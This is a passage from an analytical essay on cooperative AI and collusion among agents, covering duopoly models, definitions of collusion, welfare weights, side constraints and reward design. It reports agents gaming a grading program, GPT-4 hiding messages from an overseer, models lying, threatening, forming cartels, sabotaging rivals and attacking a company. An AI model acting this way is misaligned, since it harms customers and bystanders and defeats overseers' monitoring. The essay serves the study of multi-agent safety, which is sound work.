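Olson's theory can support the case for better cooperation. If small groups already organise well, tools that make organising easier might help customers more than firms. That depends on whether customers get the tools, and whether firms first use them to strengthen their own agreement.

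Olson also argued that broad groups have more reason for restraint, because their members bear more of the harm they cause. In the duopoly, if the firms' owners were also customers and bore more than two sevenths of the customers' loss, they would lose more as buyers than the 225 they gained as sellers. Cooperation among broad groups may therefore be safer than cooperation among narrow ones, even if both are equally skilled.

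### Choosing which skills to develop

Because skills differ in how they can be used, Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers could favour those that help cooperation more than coercion. This is a form of differential development, which means advancing safer technologies ahead of more dangerous ones. They suggest candidates such as cheap talk, multilateral commitments and trusted mediators. Their main concern is to avoid helping agents threaten or deceive each other. Avoiding tools that would also help a cartel is a separate and harder problem.

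Cheap talk means messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Dafoe and colleagues think it may favour cooperation because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. Being able to ignore messages protects the recipient, but it doesn't protect a customer from a private conversation between two sellers. If the sellers interact repeatedly, talk can help them agree on a price and explain an accidental price cut.

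Agents may also accept a channel they should refuse. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether twelve language models would accept optional tools for colluding. Agents could recognise that a tool was unfair and accept it anyway. Some agents that refused a tool described as unfair might accept it if that description were removed.

A unilateral commitment binds one party without anyone else's consent, which makes it useful for extortion. For example, a factory owner could commit to polluting a stream unless a farmer pays. Everyone bound by a multilateral commitment has to agree to it, so it is harder to use against them, but this doesn't protect anyone else. In Aghion and Bolton's model, the buyer and seller willingly accept a contract that leaves the newcomer worse off.

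A multilateral commitment would also solve the duopolists' main problem. Suppose each firm agrees to pay the other 120 if it produces 30 units instead of 22.5. If only one firm breaks the agreement, it earns 1,005 after the payment, less than the 1,012.5 it would earn by keeping the agreement. The contract makes the lower output more profitable for each firm whatever the other does.

A trusted mediator could achieve the same result. Each firm would let the mediator choose its output, and the mediator would choose 22.5 for each if both took part. If only one took part, the mediator would choose 30 for that firm. Leaving would then cut a firm's profit from 1,012.5 to 900. The mediator could be honest with both firms and still help them take money from their customers.

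Experiments suggest that AI agents can use mediators and contracts to cooperate more. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde, September 2026) reports tests of six language models in social dilemmas, scored so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation. The models averaged 0.072 without help, 0.695 with mediators and 0.801 with contracts. Showing agents a partner's past behaviour, a simple form of reputation, raised the score only to 0.321.

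By the accompanying theorem, contracts, mediation, repetition and reputation can each stabilize any outcome that every player strictly prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. The theorem also applies to the duopolists' cartel, since both prefer its 1,012.5 to 900. Tewolde acknowledges that agents might collude at others' expense and is still studying whether the mechanisms can support useful cooperation without helping such collusion.

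Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, a safeguard that mathematical contracts lack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, announced in 2026 with Google DeepMind and other partners, cites a proposal for infrastructure that would let AI agents make secure contracts at scale without courts or other intermediaries. The fund is meant to study the risks of interacting agents, including collusion.

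### The foundation's current position

The Cooperative AI Foundation says it wants to advance skills that raise social welfare in a wide range of settings faster than skills that also serve deception or threats. But the foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, says there is no clear answer yet to what such differential development would look like in this field. It teaches that even the ability to punish others can be essential to cooperation, because social norms depend on it. The foundation's call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, asks researchers to investigate how far differential development is possible at all.

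The Cooperative AI Foundation gave 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, the political scientist who co-wrote the account of Europe's lost access, to develop measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposed testing the separate capabilities and tendencies that make up cooperative behaviour, instead of judging the behaviour as a whole. Such tests could show which skills mostly help with coercion, but they would also have to measure what happens to outsiders to identify the skills that help cartels.

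*Cooperative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI developers are building cooperative skills anyway, so the field should keep studying these skills as they emerge and try to steer them. But the research can also speed up their development. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a good benchmark motivates researchers to improve their agents' scores, and the foundation he helped start has supported benchmarks of cooperative skill for that reason.

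## The case that cooperation and collusion are the same skill

Favouring the safer cooperative skills makes sense only if researchers can tell them from the dangerous ones. If collusion is just cooperation that you don't like, they may not be able to. Agents that cooperate and agents that collude both share information, divide up work, rely on each other's results and keep to what they agreed. The difference is who gets hurt and whether anyone minds, and neither is part of the skill. On this view, training agents to work together on large tasks also trains them to collude.

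### One program for charities and cartels

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on the climate at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, but either fund would do better by cleaning its own streets while the other gives to the climate.

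Suppose each fund leaves the choice to a computer program, and the programs can read each other's code. One program that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time. The rest of the time it simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When it meets a copy of itself, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a run that cooperates without simulating, so both cooperate.

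If the two firms in the duopoly use the same program, with an output of 22.5 as the cooperative move, both produce 22.5 and earn 1,012.5. A firm that switched to a program that always produces 30 would earn 1,125 in 1% of cases and 900 in the rest, or 902.25 on average, so neither firm switches. The program that directed money to the climate now sustains a cartel, and only the names of the two moves have changed. The charitable version affects outsiders too, since the people of the two towns end up with dirtier streets. Conitzer and Oesterheld remark that much of their research agenda would be useful to someone who wanted to prevent cooperation.

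Collusion often looks like legitimate conduct from outside, too. *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) gives the example of three sellers who would each charge between $5 and $10 if they acted independently, depending on costs that nobody else can see. If they colluded, they would charge between $8 and $13, so a price of $8.75 could result from either.

Some evidence from AI agents suggests that the same tools serve both cooperation and collusion. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work together on 71 open problems in mathematics. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers. News of it spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. The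 experiment shows that a library built for sharing knowledge can quickly spread a way of cheating, though it doesn't show that working together made the agents want to cheat.

An ability useful for collusion can also appear without any training for it. Hammond and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, in which one language model had to pass a hidden message to another while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-2 could not do it. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to hide messages either, but because it was better with language, it got its message through undetected 26% of the time.

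### Ability and inclination

All this concerns capability, meaning what agents can do if they try, not propensity, which is how readily they do it. A locksmith can open his neighbours' doors but generally doesn't. Similarly, wanted and unwanted cooperation need the same capability, but we can't infer from this whether an agent trained for one will engage in the other.

The two do not always occur together in experiments. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) puts ten copies of a model in a game where an agent loses nothing by helping another. The agents hold different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information. Each always has two tasks, and it needs all the pieces a task requires to complete it. An agent can ask any other for a piece, and the sender keeps its own copy. Sending earns the sender nothing, but the agents are instructed to maximise the whole group's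 revenue. With perfect play, they would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish its tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 86% when it only had to answer requests and 26% when it had to make them. General capability did not predict performance across the eight models tested, although that is a small sample.

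The method measures willingness imperfectly. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered about 95% of the requests it received, yet it reached only 17% of perfect play when the software made the requests. Something about the automated requests seems to have changed its behaviour. Still, the remedies that worked also suggest two separate faults. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that lacked skill, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

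Conflicts between agents support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of a model, unaware of each other, each had to translate the same program into a different language. They soon began to sabotage one another. Mythos 5 ended the fight with a truce in 98% of its runs. But Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that prosocial behaviour does not simply increase with other capabilities.

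These experiments separate being able to help from being willing to help. The inseparability argument also requires that an agent inclined to help its teammates will help them against outsiders. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post by Anderson from August 2026, gives evidence on both sides. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to one another, as they did during their attack on the company Hugging Face. On the other hand, Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

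The second case fits poorly with the inseparability argument, because the cartels seem to have come from training for tough competition, not teamwork. It also shows that a developer can reduce a model's inclination to collude by changing its training. This would be more reassuring if we knew whether the change made Opus 4.8 easier to exploit.

Separating capability from propensity also improves tests. A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard would stop collusion should try it on agents trained to coordinate as well as possible, because a safeguard that stops only clumsy agents will fail as agents improve. Tests of when collusion starts should use ordinary agents and judge them by their actions, because what they say is a poor guide. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, measures collusion by how far the group falls short of its best joint result. It found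 that agents often planned to collude but didn't. Theorists have begun to make the same distinction between capability and propensity. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) gives propensity its own parameter in a model of two sellers who take pricing advice from the same language model.

The strongest version of the argument is only that developers can't give agents the ability to cooperate without also giving them the ability to collude. Developers can therefore only try to make agents inclined to cooperate but not to collude. Such agents have to be able to tell the two apart, so somebody has to define the difference.

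### Five cases for a definition

The proposed definitions disagree about five ordinary cases: two firms secretly fix a price; friends plan a surprise party; two business partners work privately on a plan that will take trade from their rivals; an agent openly tells its operator that another agent has falsified test results; and a group of agents breaks into a bystander's computers without trying to hide it.

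Most people would call the price-fixing and the break-in collusion, but not the other three. The table compares that judgement with the results of applying several definitions.

| Test for collusion | Price cartel | Surprise party | Business plan | Report of wrongdoing | Open break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgement | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Joint gain at a victim's expense | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
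| Secret agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Social disapproval | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Harm, as the operator judges it | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Harm, as the affected party judges it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table omits Hammond and colleagues' definition, unwanted cooperation, because applying it requires specifying whose wishes count. Shareholders, for example, want a cartel that customers don't. The definition does have one advantage. Traditional definitions mostly concern rivals who cooperate instead of competing, while this one also covers agents that were never rivals but share a goal that people would reject.

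In 2023, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, offered a formal alternative. Collusion in the usual sense involves a secret agreement, an intention to work together and a joint benefit at someone else's expense. They kept only the last, because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it or intend it. Call a full description of how every player behaves a joint policy. A new joint policy $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to an old one $\pi$ if, for at least two colluders and at least one victim,

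$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every colluder } j, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every victim } i,$$

where $U$ is a player's payoff. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both policies are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

The duopolists' agreement is weakly collusive, since both firms gain and their customers lose. If the firms meet only once, it isn't strongly collusive, because either could earn more by breaking it. But under the definition, only players in the game can be victims, so the agreement counts as collusive only if the customers are included as players.

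The formula also contains no condition about who did what. Suppose the firms are already colluding and a price war breaks out. Every customer gains and both firms lose, so by this definition the customers have colluded against the firms, although all they did was buy cheaper goods. The definition also counts the business partners as colluding, since they gain and their rivals lose, and the agent and operator who benefit from exposing a cheat, since the cheat is worse off.

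Defining collusion as secret agreement avoids most of these puzzles and matches the dictionary. It also works well while people can still switch off an AI system whose plans they discover, since dangerous coordination would then usually have to be secret. But the definition also covers surprise parties and most business plans. A narrower version would count only what agents hide from the people responsible for them. That excludes the parties and business plans, but it also excludes a cartel of agents whose owners know about it. Neither version covers agents that openly attack a bystander. Secrecy can also be hard to establish. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) examined one set of tests in which agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

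Social disapproval gives the expected answer in all five cases, but this is weaker evidence for the definition than it seems, because the expected answers are themselves social judgements. The definition gives the wrong answer when society judges wrongly. Much of Europe tolerated cartels before the Second World War, though their customers still paid higher prices. A couple whose harmless relationship scandalises their village would count as colluding when they arrange to meet. Society may also have no settled opinion about something two AI agents have just invented.

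Rose and colleagues object to basing a definition on payoffs, because nobody knows whether language models have coherent preferences. They note that no agent ended up worse off in the attack on Hugging Face, and that the harm that mattered was to the company. Their definition requires that at least two agents communicate and then take harmful actions. People outside the group, such as the operator or the affected party, decide what counts as harmful. They would have preferred to require that the communication caused the harm, but showing this usually requires rerunning events without the message, so they require only that the two occur together.

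Under this definition, watching another agent's past actions counts as communication, so sellers who never exchange a word are included. So is any baker who reads the price list in a competitor's window, which means that in practice the classification depends almost entirely on whether the conduct is judged harmful, and that depends on who judges. The firms that run the pricing agents have no complaint about the cartel, so customers have to be the judges in that case. But if affected parties always judge, the rivals will condemn the business plan and the exposed cheat will condemn the report, so no single choice of judge gives the ordinary answer in every case.

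Another definition, from *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, treats collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents. This works well for an agent that is supposed to check another's work but lets errors through. But a pricing agent that is told to earn as much as it can and fixes prices with a competitor has arguably kept to its role.

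### Whether a rule can be taught without a neutral definition

Collusion is still a useful concept, even though it can't be defined without a value judgement. Competition law rests on the judgement that rival firms should not protect their incomes at their customers' expense. Once legislators have made that judgement, they can turn it into a rule against agreeing on prices, and officials can enforce the rule without revisiting the judgement in each case.

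*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists the tools people have developed against collusion, including penalties, leniency for members who confess, protection for whistleblowers, audits, and markets designed to make collusion harder. It proposes ways to apply each tool to AI agents, but warns that it may be difficult to attribute a group's actions to particular agents.

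Rose and colleagues' main experiment partly supports this reply. They trained detectors on the internal activity of language models, using committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then tested the detectors on a blackjack game in which agents passed each other hidden signals. The best detector for each of four models scored at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every colluding group above every innocent one. It needed only examples that people had labelled, not a theory of collusion. The detectors carried over only partly to agents that had begun to collude without instructions, so they may have learned in part to recognise agents that had been told to collude.

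Teaching the agents themselves a rule is harder. Rose and colleagues cite work by Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) showing that explicitly prohibiting collusion doesn't by itself stop it when agents are under pressure to maximise a result. Training could also overcorrect. An agent that learned never to join one party against another might refuse to help a tenant bargain with her landlord.

The reply shows that a definition can depend on people's values and still be useful to trainers and regulators, but it still has to specify whose values. The gardener decides what counts as a weed because it is her garden, but agents that set prices or write software affect many people who disagree. Developers therefore have to choose a welfare boundary and justify it. If they count the customers' losses but not a rival's lost trade, their rule forbids the cartel and allows the business plan. They could defend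 that choice by arguing that undercutting a rival mostly moves money, while a cartel also destroys value. The same rule would forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down, unless the developers also counted the people whom a slower pace would protect.

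## Counting everyone's welfare or forbidding harm to outsiders

Developers who want to protect outsiders can give agents an inclusive welfare objective, which counts the welfare of everyone affected. Or they can leave each agent loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and add what philosophers call a side constraint, a limit that holds however much the principal would gain by breaking it. Either approach would stop the two firms in the duopoly from charging the monopoly price, but customers would pay a different price under each.

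### The argument for counting everyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for an inclusive objective in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagined someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of ending up in the place of any member. A person who is rational about risk picks the society with the highest expected utility. Because the chances are equal, that is the society with the highest average utility and, if the population is fixed, also the highest total.

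Suppose the duopoly has two owners and 1,000 customers, and a pound is worth the same to each of them. Someone about to become one of these 1,002 people at random has 2 chances in 1,002 of gaining £112.50 from the cartel and 1,000 chances in 1,002 of losing about £0.79. The cartel would cost him about £0.56 on average, so he would vote for rivalry.

A forum post, *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, points out that Harsanyi thought equal weights for everyone's welfare followed from rationality alone. Harsanyi claimed too much, because his thought experiment already contains a moral assumption. An owner who knows he is an owner can ask why he should choose as if he might have been a customer.

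Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't need the imaginary lottery. If each person's preferences, and society's, obey the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem leaves the weights open, so a society could count each pound a customer gains or loses as a penny and still meet its conditions. Amartya Sen later objected that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off they are.

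Many economists wanted to judge policies without comparing one person's happiness with another's. The Kaldor–Hicks test, named after two economists who proposed versions of it in 1939, counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Forming the cartel fails this test, but breaking it up passes because the customers gain 787.5 and could pay the firms the 225 they lose.

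Critics object that the compensation is hypothetical. In the version of the cartel where cooperation cuts the cost of a unit from 10 to 2, the firms gain 601 and the customers lose 599.5. The cartel passes the test by 1.5, even though no customer has to receive anything. Tibor Scitovsky found a logical problem with the test in 1941. After a change that passes the test is made, reversing it can also pass, because the change alters what people own and therefore what they could pay.

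The test also implicitly compares people. A policy that takes £100 from a poor family and gives £101 to a rich one passes, which makes sense only if a pound matters equally to both. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists need such comparisons to address equality and distribution, and he defends making them openly. One of his tools is Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Whether or not that works as a unit, a designer who adds up money has already chosen how much weight to give each person.

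### How much weight customers need

Let $\lambda$ be the weight that two cooperating firms give to their customers' surplus, from 0 for none to 1 for the same weight as profit. They choose their total output $Q$ to maximise

$$(90-Q)\,Q + \lambda\,\frac{Q^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the joint profit, since a unit sells for $100-Q$ and costs 10. Setting the derivative, $90 - 2Q + \lambda Q$, to zero gives

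$$Q = \frac{90}{2-\lambda}.$$

| Weight on customers | Output | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.50 | 3,037.50 |
| 0.25 | 51.4 | 48.57 | 1,983.67 | 1,322.45 | 3,306.12 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 0.75 | 72 | 28 | 1,296 | 2,592 | 3,888 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |

If the cooperating firms give their customers' welfare a weight of one half, they produce the same amount as they would as selfish rivals. At any lower weight, the customers are worse off than under rivalry, by about 478 at a weight of 0.25. So agents that give some weight to outsiders' welfare can still harm them more by cooperating than selfish agents would by competing.

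The earlier comparison seems to suggest a lower threshold because it allowed only two outputs, 45 under the cartel and 60 under rivalry. Owners choosing between those two preferred rivalry if they bore more than two sevenths of their customers' loss. Firms that can choose any output and give their customers a weight of two sevenths choose 52.5.

The threshold also rises with the number of firms that cooperate instead of competing. If $n$ identical firms compete, they produce $90n/(n+1)$ units in total. If they cooperate, they produce as much only if $\lambda$ is at least $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

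A different problem appears if the firms keep competing. If each firm maximises its own profit plus half the consumer surplus, ignoring the other firm's profit, together they make 90 units and earn no profit. Any higher weight on consumer surplus pushes the price below cost. One half is therefore the lowest weight that protects customers when the firms cooperate, and the highest the firms can use without making a loss when they compete. A developer can't choose the weight well without knowing whether the agents will cooperate or compete.

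### Limits on what agents may do

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued for side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) quotes his description of rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do". On this view, people may pursue any goal as long as they violate nobody's rights in doing so.

Nozick contrasted this with what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the goal is to minimise the total number of rights violations. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent man. He should execute the man if the goal is to minimise violations, but he must not if rights are side constraints, even though the rioters will then violate more people's rights.

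A pricing agent could face a similar choice if a cartel invited it to join and joining would let it collect evidence to break up three other cartels. An agent that aimed to minimise the number of cartels would join, but one under a side constraint against joining cartels would refuse. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a model's constitution, which contains the stricter rule that agents may not break a moral constraint even to stop others committing similar or worse violations.

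Nozick's reason was that people are separate. Someone may accept a painful operation for better health because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit, but when one person suffers for another's benefit, no one gets both. The philosopher Mack, who has compared Nozick's and John Rawls's replies to utilitarianism, thinks this separateness has important implications for how people may treat each other.

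There is also a practical argument for rigid limits on AI agents. An agent that is allowed to do harm to prevent greater harm has to judge what would otherwise happen, so anyone who can deceive it about that can persuade it to do harm. A limit without this exception is harder to exploit. It is also easier for an inspector to check whether an agent made a forbidden agreement than whether it gave the right weight to the welfare of millions of people.

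Side constraints must specify which actions they forbid, and Nozick's own list of rights wouldn't help the bakers' customers. He wanted the state to protect people against force, theft and fraud, and two bakers who agree on a price commit none of these. The law could supply the constraints instead. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for "law-following AIs", which refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues for training agents to be loyal to their principals except where an action would break the law. These rules would forbid an agreement like the bakers', but might not cover two agents that had learned to match prices without agreeing to do so.

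Developers can also combine the approaches. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance in which Anthropic compares its model Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but follows the safety codes that protect other people. In the same guidance, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh possible harms against benefits and to consider how many people they affect, which is closer to an inclusive objective.

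In the duopoly, a suitable side constraint would require the firms to leave customers at least the surplus of 1,800 they have under rivalry. Since that surplus is $Q^2/2$, the firms have to make at least 60 units. Their joint profit falls as output rises above 45, so they make exactly 60. Profit and customer surplus then total 3,600, the same as under rivalry and 450 less than the 4,050 that equal weights would produce. The firms have no reason to make more, even though each further unit up to 90 is worth more to a customer than it costs to make.

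The constraint looks better if cooperation saves money. If cooperating cuts the cost of a unit to 2, firms under the constraint still make 60 units, sell them at 40 and earn 2,280. The total is 4,080, against 3,601.5 for the unconstrained cartel. The firms can cooperate to cut production costs but can't raise the price. However, they keep all the savings. If they instead gave their customers' welfare a fixed weight of 0.5, they would make about 65 units and pass on some of the savings by lowering the price to about 34.70.

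### Objections to counting everyone

An objective that counts everyone's welfare requires information about people who may never have expressed a preference. A seller can see roughly what the bread was worth to a customer who stops buying when the price reaches 55, but neighbours who breathe in smoke leave no such record. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) tried to supply this information by assuming that others value certain things as the agent does. That may work between similar robots that both need to recharge, but an agent that isn't bothered by noise wouldn't learn that it disturbs the neighbours' sleep.

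Rough estimates can still be useful. If the firms give their customers equal weight but underestimate the customers' surplus by half, the effect is the same as a weight of 0.5, and the customers do no worse than under rivalry. Accuracy matters more when a decision is close, or when the agent is so unlike the people affected that it can't tell whether they gain or lose.

The second objection is that maximising a total can sacrifice a few people for many. With equal weights, the two owners each lose the 900 they earn under rivalry so that 1,000 customers can gain 2.25 each. Most people won't be troubled by that, but the same reasoning could justify the sheriff. The Pomona notes give the utilitarian reply that an execution would have many other consequences, which might outweigh the ten lives. Utilitarians can also give extra weight to a loss that ruins someone, since money is worth more to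 those who have little of it. These replies depend on the facts, and if the execution could stay secret and would save ten people, a utilitarian has to approve of it.

Someone can accept the objection without accepting Nozick's position. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes him for moving from "to some extent" to "entirely". People's separateness may limit what others can impose on them without making every limit absolute. Nozick left open whether someone may break a constraint to avert a catastrophe.

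The inclusive objective also makes an agent disloyal to its principal. Suppose one duopolist uses an agent that maximises total welfare and the other uses an agent that maximises its own profit. The inclusive agent keeps producing as long as a unit is worth more to buyers than it costs to make. It makes all 90 units at a price of 10, the rival makes none, and neither firm earns anything. The inclusive agent's owner has given up a profit of 900. Few firms would choose such an agent, and those that did might not survive long enough to help anyone. A side constraint against agreeing on prices would leave each firm with 900.

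The law also limits loyalty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that the law of agency concerns the principal, the agent and the third party who deals with the agent. If principals could keep the agent's profitable contracts and disown the others, third parties couldn't rely on agents. This supports limits on loyalty, but not equal concern for everyone. For example, a lawyer must not lie to the court, but she isn't expected to care as much about the other side's case as about her client's.

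A more promising reply is to apply the inclusive objective to rules instead of individual decisions. Lawmakers or developers would count everyone's welfare when deciding what agents may do, and the agents would then serve their principals within those rules. Harsanyi later defended a version of utilitarianism that evaluates rules this way. This approach makes the two proposals compatible, because everyone's welfare determines which side constraints agents have. But lawmakers and developers can't foresee everything, so an agent may find a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid.

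### Objections to constraints

What a constraint against harm requires depends heavily on the baseline against which harm is measured. If the baseline is rivalry, the constraint raises output from 45 units to 60. If it is a long-standing cartel, the constraint changes nothing. If it is a right to buy at cost, the constraint requires 90 units and leaves no profit, which is also the result of giving everyone's welfare equal weight.

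Technical work on AI safety can use even weaker baselines. Researchers often compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If the two firms had done nothing, there would be no market, so by that standard even the cartel benefits its customers. The usual answer is to take the baseline from existing law, which requires rival firms to act independently. That gives a clear result for price-fixing, but only because legislators have already decided what customers can expect.

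Constraints also handle small risks badly. An action that exposes each of 10 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death will kill ten of them on average. If the constraint forbids any risk to anyone, agents can't drive a car, but if it ignores risks as small as one in a million, they can impose this risk repeatedly. Nozick discussed such cases in a chapter on risk, but according to Reason's review of his book, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, he developed only part of a theory there.

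The same problem arises with small losses. Each of the cartel's 1,000 customers loses about 0.79, so a constraint that ignored losses below 1 would allow the cartel. Developers could instead limit total harm. This works in both examples, but it requires adding up harm across people, which Nozick wanted to avoid. Developers would also have to add up harm across agents, since thousands of copies of an agent could each stay just below the limit.

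Finally, a constraint against making anyone poorer would forbid ordinary competition, as the example of the new bakery showed. It would also protect an existing cartel, because a firm that leaves reduces its former partner's profit. If nobody may be worse off than they are now, then no agent may start a cartel or end one. (Payments between the parties might break the deadlock.)

Developers can avoid this by restricting conduct instead of losses. An agent could be free to undercut a competitor but not to threaten him, deceive his customers or agree with him on a price. The deontological constitution from *Emergent alignment* offers one reason to draw the line there, because it treats harm that someone intends, as a means or an end, as worse than harm that he only foresees. A new baker may foresee that the old one will lose business but would be just as happy if he found other customers, whereas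 a cartel's extra profit comes directly from its customers' loss. Rules about conduct are also easier for agents to follow, but they miss harmful conduct that isn't on the list, and some people would want exceptions for groups that they think may rightly cooperate against an outsider.

### How developers can build them into learning agents

The simplest way to include other people in a learning agent's objective is to add their estimated payoffs to its reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, developed several versions. In the basic one, the agent completes its task and leaves the world in some state $s'$ for whoever comes next. Its reward for the last step is

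$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward, and $V(s')$ is what somebody else can expect to achieve from the state the agent leaves behind. The agent doesn't know other people's values exactly, so it averages over several possibilities $V$ with probabilities $P(V)$. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's.

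One experiment put two simulated agents in a workshop with a single key, which each needed to make a box. When the first agent gave no weight to the second's welfare, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. At any weight between about 0.011 and 1, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point to −25 and raised the second's by 90 points to −33. At weights above 1, it let the second agent go first, which swapped their scores.

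A tiny weight was enough in the workshop because the first agent gained almost nothing from causing the harm. The duopolists need a weight of one half because their extra profit comes from harming their customers. Tests with mislaid keys may therefore make small weights look safer than they are.

Large weights can also cause problems. In another example, three agents headed for an exit, and the shortest path crossed a garden that belonged to one of them. With no weight on the gardener, the learning agent walked through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it went around. With a weight of 10 it took a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which forced the third agent to take a longer path too.

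A more limited alternative is to penalize side effects, the unwanted effects of an agent's actions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replaced $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state of the world. The agent then loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains nothing by making them better off. When several agents wanted to play with the same doll, an agent trained on the average put it near most of the others. An agent trained with the penalty left it where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others.

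Earlier methods mostly penalised an agent for reducing its own future options, so counting other people's options was an advance. But the agent will still do harm if its own gain is large enough, because a penalty is weaker than a side constraint. The penalty also uses the starting state as its baseline, so it would protect an existing cartel. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list further limitations. An agent may leave its task unfinished to avoid the penalty, and nobody has a reliable way to put different people's values on one scale. A malicious user could also set the coefficients so that the agent tries to make others worse off.

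Penalties for one agent may miss harm that several cause together, such as two discharges into a river that are harmless separately but poisonous when they mix. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing work had studied single agents, and suggested that agents might also help by reversing each other's side effects. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addressed side effects involving several agents.

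To set a limit instead of a price, developers can use a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a limit on expected harm:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

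where $r_t$ is the agent's reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the harm it does to others, and $d$ is the most harm allowed. A common training method subtracts $\mu c_t$ from the reward, raises $\mu$ while the agent does too much harm and lowers it when there is room to spare. If the limit in the duopoly is that customers lose nothing compared with rivalry, $\mu$ settles at 0.5, the same weight as in the table. If cooperation cuts the cost of a unit to 2, it settles at about 0.37. The developer doesn't have to know the right weight in advance, only the limit.

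However, the limit applies to an average, so an agent that may cause an expected harm of 1 can do 100 units of harm in one run out of a hundred. If $c_t$ is never negative, setting $d$ to zero rules this out, and so does removing the forbidden actions from the agent's choices.

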